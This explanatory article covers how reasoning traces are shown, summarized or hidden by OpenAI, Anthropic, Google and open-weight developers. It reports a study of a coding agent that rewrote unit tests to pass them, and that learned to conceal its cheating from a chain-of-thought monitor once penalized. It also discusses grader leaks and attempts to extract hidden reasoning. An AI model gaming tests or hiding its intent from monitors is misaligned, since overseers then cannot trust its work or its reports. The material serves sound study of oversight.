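# Raw and summarized reasoning traces, and what outsiders can observe of model thinking

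## What raw traces, summaries and omitted traces are

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text before it gives its answer. Given a mathematics problem, it first produces calculations, false starts and checks, and then a short answer. The intermediate text sometimes runs to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers usually train models to do this by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

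A raw trace, or raw chain of thought, is the working text exactly as the model generated it. Anyone can read the raw traces of an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, because anyone can run it. Closed services run the model on machines that the customer does not control, and they often show less. Some show a summary, which is a shorter text about the raw trace written by another model, the summarizer. Others return an omitted trace, which means the user gets no readable text, only an encrypted copy or a token count.

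### Why the working text exists

A language model produces one token at a time, and it can do only a limited amount of computation for each. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare it to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add a single word. A long problem is solvable only if the person leaves intermediate results on the board for the next interval. In symbols:

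S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

Here S_0 is the user's input, M is the model, and ⊕ appends the new token to the sequence so far. Nothing else carries information from one cycle to the next. (Real systems do cache some internal values, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens.)

Reinforcement learning makes a habit of this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it trained a model named R1-Zero. For each question the training system sampled 16 outputs, each with a working text and a final answer, and a program checked the answers. In mathematics a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model earned a further reward for putting its working text between prescribed markers. The system then scored each output against the others in its group:

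A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Suppose that all 16 outputs follow the format and 4 of them give the right answer. Those four then score about +1.7 and the twelve wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the right outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely, including their working text, although the reward doesn't depend on what that text says. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew steadily longer. DeepSeek did not reward length itself, so a likely reason is that longer texts more often ended in right answers.

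Text that exists because it helps a model produce answers need not describe how the model produced them. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) in which each term depends on the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth term needs the first five written down, but those five numbers don't explain the sixth. The program would work just as well if it added ten to every number it wrote and subtracted ten whenever it read one, though the written numbers would then be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24.

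Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace states the factors that produced the answer. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the post introducing a reasoning mode for its Claude models, that models "very often" base decisions on factors that their traces leave out. Monitorability, a separate property, is how well a reader can use the trace to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. A trace that omits half of the computation could still reveal a plan to cheat on a test.

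### One request through a closed service

Readers of *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for programmers, can piece together most of what happens to a trace after a customer's program sends Claude a question.

The model first writes the raw trace on the server, and no display setting returns it to the customer. Safety systems may also withhold passages of the reasoning, in which case the customer receives a separate block of encrypted data with no readable text. In early 2025, when Anthropic still displayed Claude's raw traces, it planned to withhold passages rarely, for potentially harmful content on topics such as cyber attacks and dangerous weapons. Users would see the notice "the rest of the thought process is not available for this response", but the model could still write and use the withheld passage.

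If the customer has asked for a summary, the summarizer, a different model from the one the customer called, writes it from the raw trace. The customer can read only this summary of the reasoning. The reasoning model never receives the summary, so the summary's wording cannot influence the answer.

The customer's program receives an encrypted copy of the full trace, which Anthropic calls a signature, along with the summary or, if the trace is omitted, an empty field. The customer can store the signature but not read it. When the conversation continues, the program sends the signature back unchanged, and the server decrypts it and reconstructs the original trace for the model. If the customer adds text to the empty field before sending it back, the server ignores that text. The model therefore resumes from the raw trace, while the user has only the summary or nothing. Recent Claude models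 keep the traces of all earlier turns by default, while many older ones keep only those of the current turn.

Other closed services work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes an encrypted copy of the reasoning for customers whose data OpenAI may not retain. The server decrypts the copy in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every reasoning step has an encrypted signature, but the summary is optional and may be empty.

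### The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462

Anthropic's documentation uses the example of a request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's algorithm takes three divisions: 1071 is 2 × 462 with remainder 147, 462 is 3 × 147 with remainder 21, and 147 is 7 × 21 with no remainder. The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. The customer would receive the following under the two display settings.

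| | Summarized | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text about the reasoning | "Use Euclidean algorithm", the three divisions, "GCD = 21" | None: the field is empty |
| Encrypted copy of the raw trace | Yes | Yes |
| Answer | 21, with or without the steps | 21, with or without the steps |
| Tokens on the bill | Full raw trace plus answer | Full raw trace plus answer |

Omitting the text lets the answer start sooner, because the server has no summary to send first, but it does not make the request cheaper. Customers pay for all the tokens that the reasoning model generated, and they cannot tell how many there were from a five-line summary. In a comparable case from OpenAI, a request for a joke to o4-mini, a 2025 model, used 148 output tokens, of which 128 were reasoning that the customer never saw. A sample in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186, almost the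 same proportion. Google also charges for the full thought tokens, although its service outputs only the summary. An outsider can therefore sometimes learn how many tokens a raw trace contains even when all of its text is hidden.

Anthropic prints the divisor example twice, once as a complete response and once streamed in pieces, with the same question, model and display setting. The first summary opens with "Use Euclidean algorithm", which has no grammatical subject, while the second opens with "I need to find the GCD". These documentation samples may have been tidied, so they are weak evidence about how Claude behaves. They do show that the presence or absence of "I" in a summary doesn't necessarily indicate whether the raw trace had one.

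### Persona, character training and voice

The answer to the divisor question also uses "I" ("I'll use the Euclidean algorithm"), and its speaker is easier to identify. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. Users mainly deal with this character, roughly as readers of a novel deal with its hero and not its author. The assistant persona, in this sense, is the character a model takes on when it addresses users, including its manner and values.

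Character training shapes the manner and values of a model's answers. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers train models after the first phase, explains that it uses existing algorithms with a more precise target, the features of the model's language. Anthropic has published some of the traits it aimed for, written in the first person, including "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, quotes the company's account of the procedure, in which Claude writes several replies to a message in line with the traits and ranks them by how well they fit. A second model learns from those rankings and then supplies the training signal, while researchers check how each trait changes Claude's behaviour.

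Developers can exclude the raw trace from the training that gives a model's answers their character, or they can train the trace's style directly. Anthropic said in February 2025 that it had not applied its standard character training to the thought process of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give the model maximum leeway, and warned users that the thinking would seem "more detached and less personal-sounding" than the answers. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while its successor, R1, wrote "I" more often. DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on first-person examples because it expected users to find them more engaging, and it acknowledged that the effect might lead users to place unwarranted trust in the model.

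Trace voice is the observable manner of a trace. Much of it comes down to things that a reader, or a short program, can count:

- the grammatical person: "I", "we", or sentences with no subject at all
- the name for the person who asked: "the user", as if to a third party, or "you"
- hedges such as "maybe" and "probably", per thousand words
- interjections and reversals. The researchers behind *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where R1 reconsiders what it has written
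- headings, bold type and lists, as against running text or bare equations
- register and vocabulary: whole polite sentences, or clipped notes with private abbreviations
- the mixture of languages. R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in one trace, and DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, at a slight cost in performance

Two invented specimens for the divisor question mark the ends of the range. A persona-like trace might run:

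> Nice, this is a good one for Euclid's algorithm.
> I get 21, and I'd like to show you each division so you can check me.

An impersonal one might run:

> 1071 − 2 × 462 = 147. 462 − 3 × 147 = 21. 147 = 7 × 21. wait, check 21 × 51 = 1071, ok.
> gcd 21. user wants number, maybe steps. keep short.

Real traces can mix the two, with "I" in one line and "the user" in the next. The task probably matters too, since a persona can show more in advice about a quarrel than in a division problem. A fair comparison would therefore pair a trace with the same model's answer to the same question.

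The voice bears on whether the persona does the reasoning or only presents the result. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether a reasoning model treats its trace as part of the Assistant's behaviour, a record of what that character is thinking, or as internal computation that helps the model produce the Assistant's lines. In the first case, they would expect the trace to stay legible, and any honesty or care that developers had trained into the character should show up there too. In the second, a warm and candid answer would be weak evidence about the process behind it.

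Voice alone is not enough to decide between these. Levy and colleagues point out that a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" might work inside the model as a code for something else, and R1's use of "I" came partly from examples that DeepSeek wrote for that purpose. A clipped, impersonal trace doesn't rule out the persona either, since people's scratch notes seldom sound like their letters. Still, a reader who has the raw text can observe its manner without access to the model's internals. So the questions are whether raw traces sound like the assistant that users talk to, and how much of the answer anyone outside the developer can know.

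## What each developer shows of its models' reasoning, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can judge how a reasoning trace is written only from the text that leaves the developer's servers. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each changed what that text includes. Customers can use the same model through an app or through the API, which lets their own programs call the model. In an app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, the developer designs the display. Through the API, settings in each request determine what comes back, and the customer decides how much of it to pass on to others.

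### OpenAI

Ordinary users of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, never saw its raw traces. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1 on 12 September, that they would see a model-generated summary instead. It cited several considerations, including competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. The post also showed o1-preview's chain of thought on several difficult problems that OpenAI had chosen, but outsiders couldn't see the chain of thought for their own questions.

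A few people had seen more of the reasoning in briefings before the release. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that watching the chain of thought live was usually what persuaded them that the model would be important. He posted this on 6 February 2025, when OpenAI changed the display for a later model, o3-mini. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) includes his message.

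That change gave users a fuller summary of the model's reasoning but not the raw trace, although OpenAI called it an "updated chain of thought". Free and paid users got it for o3-mini, and paid users also got it for the o3-mini-high variant. Brown wrote in the same message that "these aren't the raw CoTs", only a big step closer to them, and iClarified's *OpenAI Announces Updated 'Chain of Thought' for o3-mini* (2025) also described the new text as a summary.

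DeepSeek released R1, which also displayed its reasoning, shortly before OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's. eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* described the update as following in R1's wake, and iClarified thought the new display was closer to R1's. OpenAI said it wanted to make the model's thinking easier to follow. The order of events makes competition a plausible second motive but doesn't prove it was one.

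OpenAI's API returns a reasoning summary only if the customer's request specifies a summary setting. As of June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide lists three settings, "concise", "detailed" and "auto", the last of which selects the most detailed summarizer available for the model. Not every model accepts every setting. For example, the computer-use model accepts "concise", while o4-mini accepts "detailed". For the latest models, the customer's organization may also have to complete verification before it can use the summarizer.

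Customers who do all this still don't always get a summary. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one developer reported that GPT-5 returned no summaries by default and that "auto" produced them in perhaps half of the responses, with many of the others blank. JD42, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, found that the "concise" setting had stopped returning anything. The respondent acknowledged that OpenAI's guide and its API reference were inconsistent about the settings. These individual reports can't establish how often summaries go missing, but they do mean that a blank summary is poor evidence that the model did no reasoning. The reasoning token count, which OpenAI returns with each response, is a better guide.

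By November 2026 the guide had been updated for GPT-6.2, and OpenAI still did not expose raw reasoning tokens. The guide's sample summary, about the capital of France, takes 74 words to cover Paris's history, art and culture and the wish to keep the reply brief. The answer that follows is six words long. The June version of the guide pairs this example with a request to GPT-5.5, and the November version pairs it with a request to GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same text and identification numbers. OpenAI evidently carried the sample over, so it isn't evidence of what a GPT-6.2 summary looks like.

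OpenAI has made one clear exception by letting anyone who runs its open-weight gpt-oss models read their raw traces. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises people who build products on the models not to show the traces to end users.

### Anthropic

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it showed the model's thinking "in raw form" in the API and to Claude.ai subscribers, except for rare passages that it withheld as potentially harmful. Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for future releases. A footnote described a possible compromise in which a model would be truthful when asked about its thoughts but would not reveal them by default, and could perhaps refuse certain requests.

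Anthropic changed its policy for new models in less than three months. On 22 May 2025, its *Introducing Claude 4* announced "thinking summaries", in which a smaller model would condense lengthy thought processes. Anthropic said that only about 5% of traces needed summarizing, because most were short enough to display in full. Users who needed raw traces for advanced prompt engineering (refining the instructions given to a model) could contact its sales team about a new "Developer Mode". Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) quotes the company's brief explanation that the update would preserve visibility for users while better securing its models.

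The 5% is a share of traces, and the summarizer probably replaced a much larger share of the text because it worked on the long ones. If 95 traces had 500 tokens each and 5 had 20,000 each, the long ones would contain about two thirds of the text (100,000 of 147,500 tokens). Long traces would also tend to come from the hardest problems, where readers can learn the most from false starts.

By June 2025, however, the documentation for the same models had a table in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet "returns full thinking output" and the Claude 4 models return "summarized thinking". It did not say that most thinking was shown in full. Willison quoted much the same description of summaries when the models were released, so this was not a later change of policy. Anthropic also said that the first few lines of the output would be more verbose than the rest.

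The two accounts are consistent if the summarizer took over only once a trace had passed a certain length. Anthropic described it that way in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and repeated that it showed the vast majority of traces in full. Customers would then have seen short traces in full, while long ones would have begun in the model's own words and continued as a summary. Both kinds of text appeared in the same field of the response. A customer could have told them apart by comparing the bill with the length of the text, but someone with only a screenshot could not.

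Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, promised "transparency into its step-by-step thought process". After Claude 4 launched, Anthropic changed the wording in that sentence to "varying levels of transparency".

By November 2026 Anthropic had become stricter, telling programmers that the text in a thinking block is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". It still described the first few lines as more detailed for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, summarization starts from the first token, so the output no longer includes those more detailed opening lines.

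The current page's "never" is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in 2025, since the page covers Sonnet 4.5. Either Anthropic at some point began to summarize short traces too, or the current page is a simplification. Either way, the date of a sample matters, because a Claude trace saved in the summer of 2025 may be partly or wholly raw, which is not a safe assumption for one from late 2026.

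The default changed during 2026 too. The November documentation lists 19 models. For the five oldest, up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the API returns a summary unless the customer chooses otherwise. For the other 14, from Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview onwards, it returns an empty field. Customers can still get the summary by adding one setting to the request. But a program written for Opus 4.6 that relied on the default would, after a switch to Opus 4.7, have nothing to show its users. (A third setting, still in testing, keeps the reasoning empty and returns only short progress notes that some models write for the person watching.)

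Customers can't turn off thinking on eight of those 14 models either, although the models may skip it for simple requests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests that set their reasoning effort to "none". Customers of these models pay for the reasoning but can't read the original text.

A user could try to get around a display setting by asking the model to write its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that some models may refuse, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction". For these refusals, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises programmers to change the prompt rather than try the same request on another model. The footnote of February 2025 described a similar possibility. If a model does comply, it composes a new text for the user, which need not match the trace in content or style.

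It is unclear whether anyone can still buy access to the raw text. In June 2025, Anthropic used the documentation's passage on summaries to direct customers with a rare need for full thinking output to its sales team. The corresponding passage from November 2026 has no such sentence. Anthropic may have withdrawn the offer or just stopped advertising it there.

### Google

Google changed what it showed in the same week as Anthropic. Until its I/O conference in May 2025, developers could read Gemini models' raw thoughts in AI Studio, a Google website for testing prompts. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan complained that a summary had replaced the detailed thinking. A Google employee confirmed that thought summaries had launched that day in both AI Studio and the API, and that AI Studio would show them instead of the raw thoughts. The employee asked developers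 what they had used the raw thoughts for, and many answered angrily.

The API gained summaries on the same day that AI Studio lost the raw thoughts. Developers in the thread mention that users had been asking for the thinking text in the API, which suggests that it had returned none before. Nobody in the thread expressed gratitude for the change. One participant wrote that the displayed thinking often disappeared in discussions in Chinese.

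Google's later API documentation, which describes optional summaries, is consistent with the policy announced in May 2025. But it describes the service in general, so a firm claim about what a particular Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 model displays, especially in AI Studio or the Gemini app, would need evidence about that model.

### DeepSeek and other open-weight developers

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can put a new question to the model and read the whole trace, even if DeepSeek later removes the reasoning from its own app. Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Moonshot AI (with Kimi) and the French company Mistral also released open-weight reasoning models during 2025. Each company still decides what reasoning to display in its own apps and APIs, and can keep its next model closed.

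Outsiders can lose access to raw reasoning from a closed service when the developer retires a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went on returning its full thinking after Claude 4 appeared, so researchers could still collect raw Claude traces. It is no longer among the 19 models in Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, presumably because Anthropic has retired it. If so, the only complete raw Claude traces available to outsiders are those people saved in 2025 and any that Anthropic publishes. Outsiders cannot collect more by running new experiments, such as asking an old question in a different tone to see whether the trace changes.

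### New limits on the encrypted copies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also limited where customers can use the encrypted copy of a trace, which a customer's program sends back to continue a conversation. In its June 2026 guide, OpenAI told customers who do not store their conversations on its servers to ask for the copy in every request. By November the API returned it to them by default, so more customers hold encrypted traces than before.

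OpenAI removes a stored trace from a request if the customer has switched to another family of models, a less capable model in the same family, or another organization's account. It describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also requires the conversation before the trace to be unchanged, so rewriting an earlier message or tool result invalidates the trace. The trace must also belong to the same end user, whom the customer's program identifies with a label.

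Anthropic similarly restricts how customers can reuse reasoning traces. On seven recent models, if a customer changes the instructions, the tools or an earlier message, the traces after the change fail a check and the request may return an error. For affected accounts, Anthropic lets the customer drop the failed traces so the request goes through, but the model then works without them. Traces from some models also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

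Both companies keep reasoning traces when a customer switches to a stronger model and block them when the customer switches to a weaker one. In Anthropic's API, a customer who switches from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 keeps the earlier reasoning, but one who switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 loses it. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read traces that either of them wrote. OpenAI keeps compatible traces when a customer switches to a more capable model in the same family, as long as the other checks pass.

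The rules make it harder to extract hidden reasoning indirectly. Without them, a customer might recover some of the text by giving a strong model's trace to a weaker, more compliant model, or by placing the trace in a conversation designed to make a model repeat it. The rules don't change what a person sees on a screen, because the copies were already unreadable.

### The position in late 2026

These three closed services have generally moved towards showing less raw text. Anthropic went from raw traces to summaries and then to an empty field by default, Google replaced raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio, and OpenAI never offered the public raw traces from its closed models. OpenAI expanded its summaries for o3-mini and Google added summaries to its API, but neither change gave users a raw trace. The record covers only these three companies, and other closed services, such as xAI's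 Grok, may have followed a different course.

Summaries are still widely available to customers who ask for them. Where they are omitted, this is usually a default that one setting can reverse, so if a product shows no reasoning, the company that built it may have chosen not to show it. The settings below are for the APIs, except for the open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

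| Models | Default | What a customer can switch on | Who may get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models, up to GPT-6.2 | Omitted | Summary, where the model supports it; some models may require verification of the organization | No raw text on offer |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summarized, with more detailed opening lines | Nothing beyond the summary | Anthropic offered raw text through its sales team in 2025; unclear now |
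| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and later | Omitted | Summary | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini | Summary optional, sometimes empty | Summary | Unclear; raw thoughts in AI Studio ended in May 2025 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Raw, for whoever runs the model | Already raw | End users, if the product's builder ignores OpenAI's advice |
| DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight reasoning models | Raw, for whoever runs the model | Already raw | Anyone with the weights and the hardware |

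## The case for hiding raw traces

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it gave mostly safety reasons for hiding the raw traces from users, along with a commercial one. Developers have discussed the commercial reason more since they began reporting large-scale attempts to copy their models' reasoning.

### OpenAI's argument of September 2024

OpenAI hoped to use o1's traces to monitor the model. If a model set out to manipulate a user, for example, the plan might be plain in the trace while the answer looked harmless. From there the argument runs as follows:

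1. A trace can serve this purpose only if it is legible and faithful, so the model must be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form".
2. The developer therefore cannot train the trace to comply with its policies or to suit users' preferences.
3. Without such training the trace may turn out "unaligned", and OpenAI did not want to put text like that directly in front of users.
4. Users therefore get a summary, while OpenAI keeps the raw trace for monitoring.

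A developer can agree with OpenAI about training and still choose to display its model's traces, because how much unvetted text to show is a matter of judgement. In February 2025, Anthropic accepted much the same premises as OpenAI and did not apply its character training to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces, but it displayed them despite some worries.

In 2024, OpenAI described this monitoring as something it might wish to do "in the future". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and it evaluates their monitorability during training and before release. A working monitoring system that can use the hidden text therefore now exists.

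Unvetted traces could also help people do harm. A model might refuse to help someone with a dangerous weapon but still recall some of the chemistry in its trace while working out what the person wanted. Anthropic withheld passages on such topics even while it displayed everything else. OpenAI conceded in March 2025 that unrestricted traces might break some of its misuse policies, and it suggested using a separate model, a summarizer or "sanitizer", to produce a version fit for users. Under that arrangement, the policy training applies only to the second model, not to the trace.

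### What happened when OpenAI penalized "bad thoughts"

The argument depends on the claim that training a trace to look good makes it less useful to a monitor. OpenAI tested this on a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini and reported the results in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

The model worked as a programming agent. It received a partly written code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should. The model then alternated between writing in its trace and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file. Such an agent can earn its reward honestly, by finishing the code, or it can tamper with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

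OpenAI used GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, with a simple prompt to monitor an agent. One version of the monitor saw only the agent's actions, while another also saw its reasoning trace. The version with the trace caught far more of the hacking, and the actions-only version caught almost nothing that the other missed. This isn't surprising, since the traces often contained phrases such as "Let's hack". At two points in training, the agent found a hack that worked in nearly every environment, and the hacking rate stayed high until the researchers noticed and fixed the bugs.

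The researchers then trained an agent with a penalty that lowered its reward whenever its trace set off the monitor. It cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than an agent trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. OpenAI's post plots these rates over the course of training without printing values, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

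Two of the published samples show the difference. The agent without the penalty wrote that it could define a function "to skip all tests", and did so. The penalized agent opened with "Nothing problematic here", discussed a counter that seemed to increase at the wrong moment, and considered several fixes. It then replaced the line in the test that checked the counter with a statement that does nothing.

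In the penalized runs, the monitor read only the trace because the researchers wanted to study pressure on the trace by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent could get away with this kind of hacking only because the monitor didn't see its edits. A monitor that also saw the edit to the test would have had a good chance of catching it. The experiment is evidence that penalties can make a trace less informative, but much weaker evidence about how a complete monitoring system would perform.

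OpenAI's experiment also tested one particular kind of pressure, a penalty for mentioning misconduct, which gives a model a direct reason to stop mentioning it. Rewarding a model for writing "I" or using whole sentences gives it no such reason, so its trace could become chattier without becoming less candid. The effect of user preferences might fall anywhere between the two. Readers who favor a friendly trace would do little damage to its value as evidence, but readers who mark down anything alarming would be applying something close to OpenAI's penalty.

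OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on traces. It did not rule out light pressure, which in its experiments could produce more capable and better-behaved models. But it warned that developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

### How display could lead to training

The penalty changed the traces in that experiment, which no user read. Showing traces to users doesn't by itself create the same pressure, so display matters to the argument only if it leads developers to train on traces.

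Showing raw traces to users can lead a company to train the traces to suit those readers. DeepSeek had users in mind, at least in part, when it trained R1 to write in the first person. A company whose users never see a trace has little reason to do that. Still, a company can show traces without training them this way, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

User preferences about traces can also influence training unintentionally. If users rate a response while its trace is on the screen, some of them will be rating the trace. A developer that trains on those ratings is training on the trace too, whatever its policy. Hiding the raw trace prevents this, because users can then react only to a summary written by another model.

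### The safety rules in o1's chain of thought

One could object that OpenAI had already broken its own rule. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", but a few paragraphs earlier it had credited part of o1's safety to "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought".

OpenAI reported large gains from this. On a set of difficult harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, against 71.4% for GPT-4o. On StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test, o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gains can't all be attributed to the policies.

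The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught o1 the rules as material to reason with and did not score its traces for obeying them. A model trained this way would not be penalized for writing that it was tempted to break a rule. But OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how it had taught the rules. This matters because any example traces it used would presumably have shown a well-behaved model consulting its policies. A commenter on a later review of OpenAI's training raised the general concern that fine-tuning on traces might lead a model to expect that its reasoning should look nice.

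So "unaltered" can have meant at most that nobody rewarded or punished o1 for what its traces contained, not that training hadn't affected them. OpenAI's later experiment bears on this weaker condition.

### Graders that read the hidden traces

Developers still state this condition as a rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring of its trace. The guidelines also call for penalties when a model hacks its training environment, which graders would have to detect from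 what the model does.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI built a system to detect training on traces, ran it over past training runs, and found that some graders (language models that score transcripts, with the scores feeding into the reward) had been reading the traces. Redwood Research, a safety research group, saw a draft of OpenAI's account and assessed it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose raw traces were hidden from customers, a grader with access to the traces had scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or training attempts.

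Anthropic exposed a larger share of traces to the reward function, about 8%, through a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and took a long time to notice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes an earlier error with Opus 4.6 that affected far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. It lists Opus 4 as another case.

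OpenAI concluded that its own accident had probably done little harm. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the trace, and its measure of monitorability stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference in that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, almost all of which had more affected samples than any released model, deliberate pressure on traces did not change various other properties of the text.

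The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The remainder comes from effects that would be too rare to register. Suppose that a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the faulty grader scores, and that the grader marks it down each time. The share of all trajectories affected is then

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

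or 15 in a million. Over a very large training run, the model could still learn to leave such remarks out. Its scores on a general test of monitorability wouldn't move, because nothing else in its traces would have changed. Nor would a comparison of graders reveal much. Two graders that never saw a trace, but had slightly different prompts, might plausibly disagree 3% of the time, which would conceal a 1% effect from seeing it. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had made the models suppress something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

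Traces can also change when no grader sees them. Training on answers sometimes changes the trace too, and developers sometimes fine-tune new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on a habit of reticence. The reviewer thought it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies related influences through two proxies, how much a model can do without a trace and how controllable its trace is. It reports that better underlying text prediction lets a model do more without a trace, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make the trace more controllable. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their traces.

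This weakens the argument for hiding traces but doesn't refute it. Hiding traces removes the pressure from users' preferences, but not the several other sources of pressure inside the company. If traces become less informative for other reasons, hiding them will also protect less.

### Copying

OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" referred to a risk that developers now describe in much more detail. Raw traces are valuable training data because they give a student model the teacher's intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts to imitate, as well as its answers. This kind of distillation is common and legitimate when a company does it with its own models, but developers object to rivals doing it without permission.

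In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI reported a campaign against its models that July, and Anthropic made new accusations in September. Tom's Hardware covers both in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

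| Campaign, as the targeted developer describes it | Scale | Attempts to obtain reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges | Prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished reply and write it out |
| Moonshot, on Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | In a later phase, attempts to extract and reconstruct traces |
| MiniMax, on Claude | Over 13 million exchanges | None described; the targets were coding and tool use |
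| A group with people linked to Moonshot at its core, on OpenAI's models | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July 2026, from over 4,000 users | All of these requests |
| Moonshot, on Claude, over ten days | Almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts | In the same report, Anthropic says that Moonshot turned stored signatures back into traces |

The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI later connected the July activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and disrupted it by 28 July. OpenAI was not sure that a single actor was responsible. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Google has documented similar activity without identifying the actors.

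These accusations come from the targeted companies, which have a stake in them. Anthropic, for instance, used its February report to argue for export controls on chips. Outsiders also cannot inspect the account records behind the attributions, and Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. But the accusations have some support from government. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a joint advisory in which three American security agencies name six companies and document attempts to extract reasoning.

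Even if the February figures are accurate, most of the exchanges they count did not target traces. MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of them, and Anthropic says MiniMax targeted coding and tool use, which a customer can collect from ordinary answers even when traces are hidden. In response to the DeepSeek prompts, Claude wrote new text rather than revealing its original traces, so hiding traces can't stop that practice either.

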